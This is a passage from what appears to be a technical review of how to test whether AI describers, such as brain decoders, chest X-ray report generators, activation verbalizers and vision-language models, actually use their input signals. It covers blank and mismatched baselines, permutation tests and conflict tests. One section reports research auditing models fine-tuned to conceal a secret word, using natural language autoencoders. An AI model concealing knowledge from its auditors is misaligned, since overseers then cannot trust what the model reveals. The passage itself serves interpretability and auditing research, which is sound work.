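The language model improved the total score by 0.06, but it improved the score on noise by 0.08, so the part that came from the brain recording did not grow. The choice of baseline also matters, because the full system beats randomly picked words, which score 0.07, by 0.18 but beats its own output on noise by only 0.10. BERTScore, which compares meanings, hardly separated the conditions, with 0.80 for real recordings, 0.78 for noise and 0.77 for random words. Even so, this system clearly uses its signal. The fMRI search decoder that Huth, Tang and their colleagues built in 2023 had a BLEU score of 0.24, which was 0.05 above its own baseline,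 according to Jayalath and colleagues.

Random picking is a misleading baseline for the direct fMRI decoder of Suvakovic and colleagues. In one test, the decoder had to pick the correct next word from 100 candidates. It succeeded 42.86 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for random picking, but it still succeeded about 43 per cent of the time with the brain input set to zero. The decoder also receives a few preceding words, and most of the 99 wrong candidates probably don't fit after them.

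Performance was slightly worse with the real scans than with blank ones. Suvakovic and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scans influence the output without improving it, but the test may be too small to show this. The reported success rates of 42.86 per cent for the first choice and 54.29 per cent for the first ten would fit 15 and 19 correct answers out of 35. With so few trials, the scans could be raising or lowering the success rate by several percentage points without the effect being detectable.

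### The same report for every patient

Radiology allows a simpler baseline that doesn't require running the generator. The evaluator writes one typical report, submits it for every patient and scores it as usual. General-purpose models already produce such reports. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, it wrote a report in the standard form and concluded that there was no acute abnormality, which would be correct for many real patients.

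Earlier, an invented Generator A missed a collapsed lung and still scored 0.88 on word overlap, because the rest of its report consisted of stock phrases. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients have nothing wrong and their radiologists' reports consist of exactly those phrases, while the other 20 have the collapsed lung. Submitting Generator A's report for all 100 would score 0.98 on average. A generator's overlap score could count as evidence that it reads X-rays only if it were higher than that.

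Giving every patient the same normal report scores zero on metrics that count only findings reported as present, but a different fixed report may score higher. If 30 per cent of patients have fluid around the lungs and the fixed report mentions fluid, its recall for that finding is 1, its precision is 0.3 and its F1 is 2 × 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.46. The evaluator should therefore use the training reports to find the fixed report that scores best on each metric, so that the test reports stay unseen.

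Many generators also receive text, such as the reason for the examination. A reason such as "known heart failure, short of breath" makes an enlarged heart and fluid likely before anyone looks at the image. The fixed report is too weak a baseline for these generators, so the evaluator should also run them with the text but without the X-ray.

### Empty inputs for a verbalizer

An activation has no obvious blank version, but there are four reasonable substitutes.

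| Substitute | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Set every number in the activation to 0. | No real activation looks like this. |
| Average activation | Average the activations from many texts at the same layer. | It is usually shorter than a real activation, because the differences between texts cancel out. |
| Random vector of equal length | Draw random numbers and scale them to the length of the activation they replace. | It may point in a direction that real activations never take. |
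| Question alone | Ask the question and insert nothing. | It works only for verbalizers that answer questions. |

The choice of replacement vector depends partly on how the system inserts it. An activation oracle divides each vector by its length, but this division is undefined for a zero vector. The evaluator therefore has to drop the term that would be added to the placeholder. This leaves the placeholder unchanged, so the test is the same as giving the oracle the question alone. The length of an average activation is not a drawback here, because the oracle rescales it.

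For a natural language autoencoder, the average activation is probably the best substitute to try first. It keeps what all activations at that layer have in common and drops most of what is particular to one text, much as a fixed report does for patients. Random vectors are more useful if they match the mean and spread of real activations, as the MEG noise did. If the substitutes give different scores, it is safest to subtract the highest.

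Some existing measures include part of such a baseline. The fraction of variance explained uses the average activation as its zero point, but it measures the reconstruction, not the claims. AObench, the oracle benchmark of Bauer and colleagues, corrects for random guessing, but a question's wording may allow better-than-random guesses, so asking the question without the activation would be a stricter test. Researchers do not yet routinely count the claims a verbalizer makes when given an empty input.

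In the study by Lek and colleagues, a judge answered about 80 to 86 per cent of classification questions correctly from descriptions in which most claims had no support. If the judge received only the description of an average activation and still answered 55 per cent correctly, the remaining 25 to 31 percentage points could be attributed to the activations. Generating that description a hundred times would also show how often a claim such as "this is an English explanatory text" appears without a real activation, which would estimate the claim's prior probability.

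### Is a blank input a fair test?

Describers seldom or never meet blank inputs in training, so what they do with one may not reveal what they do with a real signal. Ahmed and colleagues state the problem in terms of the loss, which depends only on the inputs that occur in the training data. If no training example has a black image, training places no direct constraint on the response to one. They suggest that the model behaves as if it averaged its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

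p(answer | question, no image) ≈ Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the right-hand side equals p(answer | question), which is the language prior given the question. The blank run would then measure that prior, but nothing guarantees that a model behaves this way. A model that refuses to answer or breaks down on strange input gets a very low baseline, which makes the signal seem to contribute more than it does. Counting GPT-5.5's empty responses as wrong answers would have this effect.

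A high baseline can also mislead. A model may use the picture when it has one and guess only when it doesn't. A high score without pictures therefore shows that the questions are easy to guess, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores the pictures it is given.

Training a second describer on blanks or noise instead of the signal avoids the problem of unfamiliar input at test time. The result can be very different from that of removing the signal only at test time. Suppose a report generator scores 60 with X-rays and 30 when the evaluator blanks them at test time, while a copy trained on blank images scores 55. The test-time result suggests that the X-rays contribute 30 points, but retraining shows that all but 5 of the 60 points were available without them.

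Removal at test time asks whether this particular describer depends on its signal. Retraining asks how much the signal adds to what a describer could achieve without it. For the best possible models, Ahmed and colleagues give the second quantity a precise form:

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with the image = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer, on average, once the question is known. If it is small, a model that ignores the images has almost the same loss as one that uses them, so training only weakly favors using them.

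Retraining a model without the signal suits a developer who wants to know whether a benchmark or a type of recording is worth using. It requires a full training run, and outsiders can't do it when the model is closed. Someone who has to judge the output of an already trained system needs to remove the signal at test time, preferably using more than one kind of blank input. Jo and colleagues used both methods, and their case is strong because the results agreed. The text-only model that topped the chest X-ray benchmark is a retrained baseline, so it can't show whether any other model uses its X-rays.

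A developer can also train a model to pass the blank test. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with their images and on the same questions with a black image, for which the correct response was to decline. Afterwards it never produced a mirage for a black image. But when given a mismatched real image from the same field, it answered as if the image were the right one in 91.6 per cent of cases, compared with 93.6 per cent after training on the ordinary questions alone.

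## Giving the describer the wrong signal

In a *mismatched control*, the evaluator pairs each description with the signal from a different instance, such as another patient's X-ray, and scores the pair as if it belonged together. A description that draws on its own signal should fit that signal better than it fits others, whereas a stock phrase fits them all about equally well. Because the mismatched signal is an ordinary input, this control avoids the main objection to blank images and noise.

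The simplest way to do this is to reuse existing output and score patient A's report against the facts about patient B. This isn't enough when the describer also receives text, such as the reason for the examination. That text is about A too, so the report may fit A better even if the X-ray contributed nothing. The evaluator should then keep A's text, swap in B's X-ray and score the new report against the facts about A. If the score doesn't fall, the original report didn't benefit from A's X-ray.

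A mismatched control and a no-signal baseline can lead to different conclusions about the same decoder. In the earlier example of decoded stories, two unrelated passages had a similarity of 0.8, while generic text without specific details scored 0.89. A decoder whose details have a similarity of 0.2 to the true ones scores 0.84. It scores above the mismatched control, so its output contains some information about the recording, but generic text would have scored higher.

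### Shuffling the pairs

A permutation test shows whether a better fit could be due to chance. In an invented example, a generator writes a ten-claim report on each of four patients, and a radiologist counts how many claims in each report are true of each patient.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | **8** | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Report 2 | 6 | **7** | 5 | 6 |
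| Report 3 | 6 | 7 | **7** | 5 |
| Report 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | **8** |

When each report is paired with its own patient, 30 of the 40 claims (75 per cent) are true. Across the 12 wrong pairings, an average of 57 per cent are true. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from claims that fit other patients just as well.

There are 24 ways to assign the four reports to the four patients. The correct assignment has the highest total, 30, and the next best has 28. If the reports were unrelated to their patients, every assignment would be equally likely to come first, so the correct one would do so about once in 24 times, for a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04.

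With 20 reports there are more than two quintillion assignments, so the evaluator tries a random sample of them:

p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high as the correct pairing) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A small p-value means that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, not that the signal contributes much. With thousands of descriptions, even a tiny contribution will produce a small p-value.

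The test also assumes that the instances are interchangeable, but successive brain scans are not, because each resembles the one before. Shuffling them one by one can therefore make chance matches look rarer than they are. Swapping whole stories, or shifting an entire recording by several minutes, keeps neighbouring scans together and gives a fairer result.

### Picking out the right signal

In a retrieval test, a person or a program receives a description and picks the signal it belongs to from N candidates. In the table above, reports 1, 2 and 4 fit their own patients best. Report 3 fits patients 2 and 3 equally well, so it counts as half a success. The accuracy is 3.5 out of 4, or 88 per cent, compared with 25 per cent by chance. With k guesses, the chance level is k/N.

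Generic text does no better than chance here. If a describer writes the same report for all N patients, that report leads to the same pick every time, which is right for only one of them, no matter how many of the report's claims are true.

False claims can pass, though. A caption that calls a dog on a sofa a cat will still pick out the right photograph if the other candidates show beaches and buses. What a retrieval test measures therefore depends on the wrong candidates, or *distractors*. Take a report of a small collapse of the left lung:

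| Distractor | What the report has to get right |
|---|---|
| A random patient, probably with normal lungs | That something is wrong with a lung |
| A patient with a small collapse of the right lung | The side |
| A patient with a large collapse of the left lung | The size |

Horikawa used descriptions generated from brain activity to pick the right video from 100, and succeeded about half the time, where chance is 1 per cent. Shuffling the words in each description lowered accuracy, so the original descriptions contained some information about who did what. But the shuffled versions still identified videos reasonably well, even though they can't distinguish "a bird eats a snake" from "a snake eats a bird". A list of the things in a video is often enough to pick it out from unrelated videos.

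Distractors can also be too similar. If two X-rays differ only in a line too fine for the image to record, no describer could tell them apart, so a describer's failure to do so doesn't show that it relies on the prior. Reporting results with both random and similar distractors helps, as does checking whether an expert can tell the similar ones apart.

### Decoded stories and shuffled brain scans

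Researchers often compare a brain decoder's output with text that a language model generates without brain data, as Huth, Tang and their colleagues did for their 2023 search decoder. In a significance test of this kind, which resembles the permutation test, the evaluator generates many texts without the recording, scores each against the story the volunteer heard and counts how many score at least as well as the decoded text. NIH reports that the decoder was much more accurate than chance on several measures.

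*BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) reports scores on one ten-minute story for the search decoder and the paper's own direct decoder, also called BrainLLM. The table shows BLEU-1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decoder | No brain data | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search decoder | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.243 | 0.247 |
| BrainLLM | 0.142 | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.250 |

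The recording raised the search decoder's score by 0.04 to 0.06 in each participant, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual brain. But text generated without a recording scored about four fifths as high as the decoder's output.

BrainLLM seems to gain twice as much, about 0.11, but part of its larger gain may come from learning how people tell such stories rather than from decoding the recording of the test story. The search decoder's language model had already trained on Reddit stories, which resemble the test story in style. BrainLLM used GPT-2 XL, which had trained on general text, so it could learn that style while training on the brain recordings.

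A shuffled recording removes this advantage, because the decoder keeps everything it has learned about style. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues gave BrainLLM, now built on Llama 2, a few preceding words and the brain response to the next 3 to 10 words. In the control, they used a brain response from another point in the data. They counted a win whenever BrainLLM gave the true words a higher probability with the right recording than with the shuffled one, so chance is 50 per cent.

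| Recordings | Win rate | Win rate without preceding words | BLEU-1, right recording | BLEU-1, shuffled recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira: 5 people reading sentences | 64.9% | 88.9% | 0.343 | 0.327 |
| Huth: 8 people hearing stories | 78.9% | 88.2% | 0.190 | 0.167 |
| Narratives: 28 people hearing stories | 66.5% | 67.3% | 0.138 | 0.127 |

In one case, the preceding words were "Shorter jackets are on" and the sentence continued "the cutting edge of wedding fashion for men". With the right recording, the decoder produced "the cutting edge of fashion", while the control produced "their way out of style". The recording helped more when the language model assigned the true words a lower probability, although the correlation was weak (0.08 to 0.15).

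The win rates make the benefit look larger than it would to a reader, because any increase in probability counts as a win, however small. Ye and colleagues also showed people 3,000 pairs of outputs from the Huth recordings and asked which was closer in meaning to the true words. Participants chose the output from the right recording 48.4 per cent of the time and the control output 39.2 per cent of the time (p = 0.039), and couldn't decide in the rest.

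Ye and colleagues also found that BrainLLM did significantly better with shuffled recordings than a standard language model did with no recordings. They attribute this to the style BrainLLM had learned from the dataset. They found a similar effect when they tested the search design of Huth, Tang and their colleagues, so some of that decoder's gain over text generated without brain data may not come from decoding the particular story either.

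Huth, Tang and their colleagues also trained a decoder on one person's brain activity and tested it on another person's, which it could not decode, according to NIH. The second person's recording is normal brain data, so a decoder that produced good text from its language model alone should have done equally well with it. In another test, the researchers could tell from the decoder's output which of five short stories a volunteer was imagining. This is a retrieval test with a chance level of 20 per cent, and capturing the gist of a story may be enough to pass it.

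*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger retrieval test on recordings from the Huth collection. The decoder predicts the embedding of the passage a person was hearing, without writing any text, and a program ranks about 2,000 passages by similarity to that prediction. For three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, the right passage was among the top ten 27 per cent of the time on average, and 36 per cent for the best of them. For the other five, with about four hours each, the average was 6 per cent. Chance is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. The paper gives it as 0.05 per cent, which is the chance of ranking the right passage first.

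Some of these distractors are easy to rule out and others are hard. Many come from other parts of a story, but each passage covers about eight seconds and a new one begins every two seconds, so neighbouring passages share most of their words. A decoder that finds the right moment may still rank a few neighbours above the correct passage. Jalouzot and colleagues also found that their decoders captured sentence structure better than meaning, so a correct match doesn't prove that the decoder recovered what the passage was about.

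Jalouzot and colleagues put BrainLLM through a similar test with about 1,700 passages. The right passage was in the top ten 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent by chance. Nobody had trained BrainLLM for retrieval, and they had to average its output vectors for the comparison. Even so, the contrast with its 78.9 per cent win rate shows that beating one shuffled recording is much easier than picking out the right passage among many.

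### Who lent the book?

Lek and colleagues tested activation verbalizers with both easy and hard distractors. In the easier test, a judge read only an NLA's description of an activation and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. The judge was right 96.0 to 97.6 per cent of the time with the NLAs they had retrained on three open models. If the wrong continuations are about other subjects, the judge can pick the true one from the topic alone.

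The harder test uses pairs of similar texts with different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" differs. The *hard negative* for a text is the description of its partner's activation. Lek and colleagues define the *hard-negative separation* as:

separation = log [ p(correct answer | matched description) / p(correct answer | hard-negative description) ]

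The judge has to choose between the two answers, and it assigns a probability to each. Suppose it gives "Alice" 0.8 after reading the description of the first text and 0.2 after reading the description of the second. The separation is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If both descriptions mention only that someone lent a book, the judge gives each name 0.5 and the separation is 0.

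Lek and colleagues paired texts with similar wording and wrote one question for each of the 658 pairs. They asked each question with the answers in both orders, in case the judge favored the first one. The average separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start, depending on the model, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates of reinforcement learning. This corresponds to a rise in the ratio inside the logarithm from about 1.8–3 to 3.3–11.

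The separation can grow because the matched description helps the judge or because the wrong one misleads it. Lek and colleagues measured both effects against the judge's answer without any description, which was no better than chance:

separation = gain from the matched description + penalty from the wrong one

In the example with Alice, the gain is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the penalty is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The judge is equally confident both times, but the penalty is larger because a probability can't rise above 1. This limits the gain to log 2, or 0.69, while the penalty has no upper limit. A few confident answers can therefore raise the average separation a lot.

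The gain, which is easier to interpret, rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats during training, while the penalty rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. The final gain corresponds to a typical probability of 0.68 to 0.82 for the correct answer, up from 0.5. So the descriptions contain some detail beyond the topic, but much less than one might infer from the 96 per cent accuracy on the easier test.

A higher separation doesn't mean that more claims are true, since the share of unsupported claims grew during the same training.

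### The same word in descriptions of other models

The tests so far score whole sets of descriptions. To judge a single claim, an evaluator can count how often it appears in descriptions of other signals.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on models trained to conceal a secret word. For each of four open models, they used 20 retrained versions, each with a different word. They gave each retrained version and the original model the same prompt, subtracted the original's activation from the retrained version's, and had an NLA describe the difference. None of the prompts mentioned the secret word. They sampled four descriptions of each difference and counted a hit if any contained the word.

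They then made a table for each original model, with a row for each retrained version and a column for each secret word. The diagonal shows how often the descriptions name the right word, and all other cells show false positives. Most wrong words rarely appeared, so the NLA was usually detecting something specific to each version. But for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of cases where the secret was another word, and "song" was also common. The NLA's descriptions tend to begin with the genre and format of a text, which may explain why "book" comes up so often.

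This makes the high hit rate for the "book" version much less impressive. If an auditor knows that the secret is one of 20 equally likely words, the odds of "book" are 1 to 19. Even if the NLA always wrote "book" for the right version, seeing the word would multiply those odds by only 2.5 (1/0.4), raising the probability to 12 per cent. A word that appears in 30 per cent of cases for its own version and 1 per cent for the others multiplies the odds by 30, raising the probability to 61 per cent.

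The 40 per cent figure counts four descriptions together. If they were independent and equally likely to contain the word, the figure for a single description would be about 12 per cent. An auditor who reads one description therefore needs a different false-positive rate from one who reads four.

The table also helps to check whether more training has worked. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the NLA further with a reward for naming the secret word, then tested it on seven versions that weren't used in training. It named the right word in 35.8 per cent of descriptions, up from 9.2 per cent. If it had only learned to mention more everyday nouns, the false positives should have risen too, but most stayed below 2 per cent. The exceptions included "snow", which the retrained NLA mentioned in up to 12.6 per cent of descriptions for some versions with another secret. The original NLA had mentioned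 "leaf" in about 5 per cent of descriptions for every test version, and this stopped. Because retraining can change false-positive rates in either direction, rates measured beforehand can't be reused afterwards.

### The same tokens after a different beginning

An oracle could pass many mismatch tests by recovering only the words at the positions it receives. One test in AObench, the benchmark by Bauer and colleagues, prevents this by keeping those words the same. For example, two passages might both end with "He closed the door and sat down", one after a job interview and the other after a burglary. The oracle receives only the activations from the shared words. Those activations differ because each position can draw on the earlier text, but an oracle that recovers only the words has no basis for giving different answers.

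The test checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues call it relatively clean and report that their improved training recipe raised the score significantly. They also tried rewarding an oracle on five criteria, including being specific and changing its answer when the activations came from a different context. This improved some scores and lowered others.

An oracle that samples its words may give two different answers to the same activation, so an evaluator should also run it several times on each activation. Different answers may also be wrong, so the evaluator should include questions with a known answer, such as whether the man has just been interviewed. Even correct answers don't rule out text inversion, because the activations may contain enough of the earlier text to reveal the interview or the burglary.

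## Testing on signals that contradict expectation

A system shown a photograph of a dog with four legs will write "four" whether it counted the legs or only knows how many legs dogs usually have. A photograph of a dog with five legs distinguishes the two, because only a system that counted would write "five". A *conflict test* is a set of such cases, in which the prior and the signal support different answers, so each answer shows which one the system relied on. Guesses from the prior that would usually be true are false in these cases, so checking them against the facts can catch them.

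An answer can match the signal, the prior or neither. If a model were merely bad at counting, its wrong answers for a picture of a five-legged animal would spread over three, six and seven legs instead of collecting at four, the prior's answer. Before running the test, the evaluator should check that the model gives the usual answer for the unaltered picture and that people can see the alteration.

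### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had an image generator add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures, but gave the right number for the altered ones only 2.12 per cent of the time.

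Counting legs was one of seven tasks. Others used a shoe logo with an extra stripe, a flag missing a star and a chessboard missing a piece. Across all seven, the models were right 17.05 per cent of the time and gave the usual answer 75.70 per cent of the time, so about nine in ten of their errors matched the prior.

The task with optical illusions shows why an evaluator should score altered pictures separately. Half of the figures were well-known illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal, and the other half were altered so that the circles, for example, really were unequal. The models mostly gave the textbook answer to both kinds. They were right about only 23.74 per cent of the altered figures, which implies about 78 per cent for the originals. Their overall score of 50.87 per cent looks like guessing because it averages the two.

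Image encoders seem to preserve information about the extra leg. A simple classifier that used only features from vision encoders was right about the legs 95.26 per cent of the time. The five models in the main test are closed, so this is indirect evidence about them, but it suggests that the usual answer outweighed the visual information or that later layers failed to use it.

Newer models do better on a similar test but still get about half of the altered pictures wrong. For *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, chose the count from four options. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent.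 Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got 47.5 per cent on altered ones.

In 77 per cent of their errors, the models chose the usual count. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced that answer about a third of the time, so most of the excess probably comes from the prior. Offering options made little difference to accuracy, which was 46.8 per cent on altered pictures when the models had to supply the number themselves.

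*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also used pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, and defined a correct answer and a prior-driven answer for each altered one. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3 per cent on the ordinary pictures to 46.7 per cent on the altered ones. The main prompts stated the usual fact before the question, so the test probably overstates how often a model follows its prior when the prompt doesn't mention that fact.

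| Test | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on altered pictures | Answers matching the prior | Share of errors matching the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% | about 90% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% | 77% |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 96% |

Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of pictures with a part removed, but for 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. Counting a leg that has been removed is much like mentioning a computer mouse that is not on the desk, so the results for removed parts are more relevant to hallucinated objects.

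Recognising the subject in the picture seems to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed accuracy, but blurring everything except the counted parts raised it by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their pictures, accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent. Warning the models that some pictures were altered helped about as much as blurring, and letting four models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

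An expectation can also come from the picture itself. In another task by Vo and colleagues, the marks in a grid followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and 56 per cent of the wrong counts for that cell were the number that would have fit the pattern. The models can't have learned that particular grid from text, so an answer that matches an expectation isn't always evidence of a language prior.

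### Measuring each model's own expectation

These tests assume that every model expects what people expect. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed with one another on the usual answer in fewer than 80 per cent of cases. Even without the picture, models correctly answered more than 15 per cent of the questions in existing conflict tests. Some of these were lucky guesses. In other cases the model already expected the odd answer, or the question's wording gave it away, as in "What is unusual in this image?"

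Ma and colleagues therefore ask each model the question without the picture first and treat its answer as its prior. They drop the questions it gets right and then show it the picture:

prior adherence = questions on which the model keeps its first answer / questions on which its first answer was wrong

The 4,500 test pictures show things that are rare but possible, so a model has less reason to dismiss them as errors. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models tested answered 114. Over the whole set, GPT-5.5 kept its prior answer in 26.0 per cent of conflicts, Gemini 3 Flash in 28.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 30.1 per cent of conflicts overall, so about 86 per cent of its errors matched its prior answer.

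In each of the six open families, the largest model had a clearly lower overall rate than the smallest. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate fell from 51.5 to 30.0 per cent. These figures appear to contradict the paper's conclusion that larger models are no better at resisting their priors, though that conclusion fits some categories of question better than it fits the total.

A model can give the answer its prior favors even when the picture has made the correct answer much more likely, as in the earlier calculations with odds. Ma and colleagues therefore also record how much the picture changes the log-odds of the correct answer. This is possible only for models whose probabilities are available.

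A system's failure rate on signals that contradict expectation can be much higher than its error rate in ordinary use. If one signal in a hundred contradicts expectation and the system follows its prior in half of those cases, these conflicts cause errors in only 0.5 per cent of descriptions. In medicine, though, that one signal may come from the patient who most needs an accurate report.

### A brain scan with a borrowed tumour

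Sun and colleagues included a medical task based on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A scanner can record the same slice of the brain with different settings, called sequences, which make a given tissue look bright in one image and dark in another. In 250 slices, they replaced the tumour in the image from one sequence with the same tumour from the other sequence's image. The model had to notice that the tumour did not match the tissue around it. A model that relied on the slice's general appearance would treat the altered image as an ordinary scan.

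Adding a magnified view of the tumour raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points and reduced prior-driven answers by 10.5 points, while unclear answers rose by 5.2. Some of the failures therefore came from not using small details, but part of the drop in prior-driven answers was a shift to unclear answers rather than correct ones. The results have limited bearing on report generators because the task is to judge whether two parts of an image belong together, not to report a disease.

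A test with mirrored X-rays would be closer to report writing. If an ordinary chest X-ray shows fluid on the left, the report on its mirror image should put the fluid on the right. But the heart would also point to the right, which is so rare in patients that a radiologist would first suspect someone had displayed the image backwards. The evaluator would have to state that the orientation is correct. Otherwise, reporting the fluid on the left might be more reasonable.

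X-rays of real patients with rare findings contradict expectation without any editing. If the generator reports such a finding as absent, its answer matches the prior. But the finding has to be clearly visible, because faint evidence can leave "absent" as the more likely answer even for a generator that uses the X-ray perfectly, as the earlier calculation for a finding in 10 per cent of patients showed. Radiologists who don't know the diagnosis should therefore first confirm that they can see the finding in the image alone.

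### Verbalizer questions that the text can answer

In a useful test of an activation verbalizer, the information in the target model differs from what the verbalizer would say without access to the activations. In their study of verbalization methods, Li and colleagues first checked whether the usual test questions meet this condition. In one question, the target model processes a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, and the verbalizer has to name the country paella comes from. The other questions cover currencies, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and constellations.

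Li and colleagues compared a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with the same kind of model given the text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3, both averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Ministral, the verbalizer scored 0.61 and the model with only the text scored 0.68. Patchscopes scored 0.38 on Llama 3 and 0.27 on Ministral.

This differs from a no-signal baseline because the comparison model still gets the text the target read. The result shows that a good score on these questions isn't evidence of access to anything beyond that text, but it doesn't show how the verbalizer got its answers.

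The verbalizer could have produced its answers by text inversion, which means recovering text from the activations and answering from that text. To test whether the activations hold enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its activations. Given the activations of every token, this model recovered the text nearly word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU. An ordinary Llama 3 given only the recovered text and the question averaged 0.64, the same as the verbalizer. A version fine-tuned on LatentQA's questions as text averaged 0.54.

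A single activation holds much less information. Given only one, the best inverter reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The reconstruction has the right form and year but the wrong stadium, much as NLA descriptions contain invented surnames and titles. Inverting one activation is therefore enough to produce a description with the right theme but made-up details.

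### Invented people

Li and colleagues then built a test whose answers weren't in the input text. They wrote profiles of 72 fictional people, each with a country, a sport, a board game, and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. They used language models to turn each profile into 500 biographies and interviews, and trained the target model on them. The target's only input in the test was "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the verbalizer had to supply the facts from the profile.

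The profiles had three versions. The scores are for naming the country, with Llama 3 as both target and verbalizer. The last column gives the scores of a model that received the same input as text.

| Profiles | Example | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the name | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Facts shuffled among people | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
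| Names and facts invented | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled version is a conflict test because the target has learned "France" while the name suggests "Pakistan". When Li and colleagues graded the same verbalizer's answers against the original profiles instead of the shuffled ones, its score for countries rose from 0.03 to 0.94. So almost all its wrong answers were the countries that the names suggested. The effect was weaker for other facts, with scores of, for example, 0.36 for sports and 0.17 for foods.

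The score of 0.94 is higher than the 0.72 for the target that had learned the fitting facts. If the verbalizer had been reading learned facts in the first version, that target should have scored higher.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on facts about an enlarged set of invented people, then gave it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on them. A verbalizer that reported only what the target model had learned should have scored 0, but this one scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the fact. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so guessing among them would account for 0.10 or more, though a faithful verbalizer would not have guessed.

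### What the zeros can and cannot show

The verbalizer's score of 0.00 on the wholly invented profiles may reflect missing vocabulary more than a lack of access to the information in the activations. The verbalizer had never seen the word "Veloria" and had learned to read the activations of a model that had never seen it either. Even if the activation contained a clear trace of the country, the verbalizer had no way to connect that trace with the word.

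One of Li and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They trained a verbalizer on texts about 160 invented people and tested it on 40 others whom only the target had learned about. The verbalizer could not have known the facts about these 40, because the researchers had assigned them arbitrarily. Yet after this training it scored 0.15 to 0.33, close to the 0.18 to 0.38 of simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. It needed only the names of the possible answers, and then either guessed among them or read a little from the activation. Li and colleagues instead take this result as a sign that a verbalizer needs the same knowledge as its target.

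The objection doesn't explain the shuffled version, where the answers were familiar words like "France" and the verbalizer still scored 0.03. In that version, the information may have been missing from the activation. The target trained on invented facts named the right country 86 per cent of the time when completing sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", so its weights stored those facts. But the classifiers' low scores suggest that the activation contained little of this information when the target read "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

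The answer "Pakistan" comes partly from the target and partly from the verbalizer's prior. The verbalizer would not give it for every name, so it must have used something specific to this person and then added its own associations with such names. This partial reading would pass a mismatched control, because the answer changes with the name. It is useful to someone who wants to know who the text is about, but it misleads an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, because the part that came from the target is already visible in the text.

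### Facts and secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their activation oracles, using 100 people with shuffled facts. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, not from the copies that learned the profiles. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with the full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35 per cent, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference.

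The gain on the open models is evidence that an oracle can read information from the target's weights that is not in the input, but the gain is small, and about six in seven answers were still wrong. The upper limit on an oracle's accuracy is unclear because the targets themselves recalled the facts unreliably. They answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the profiles correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

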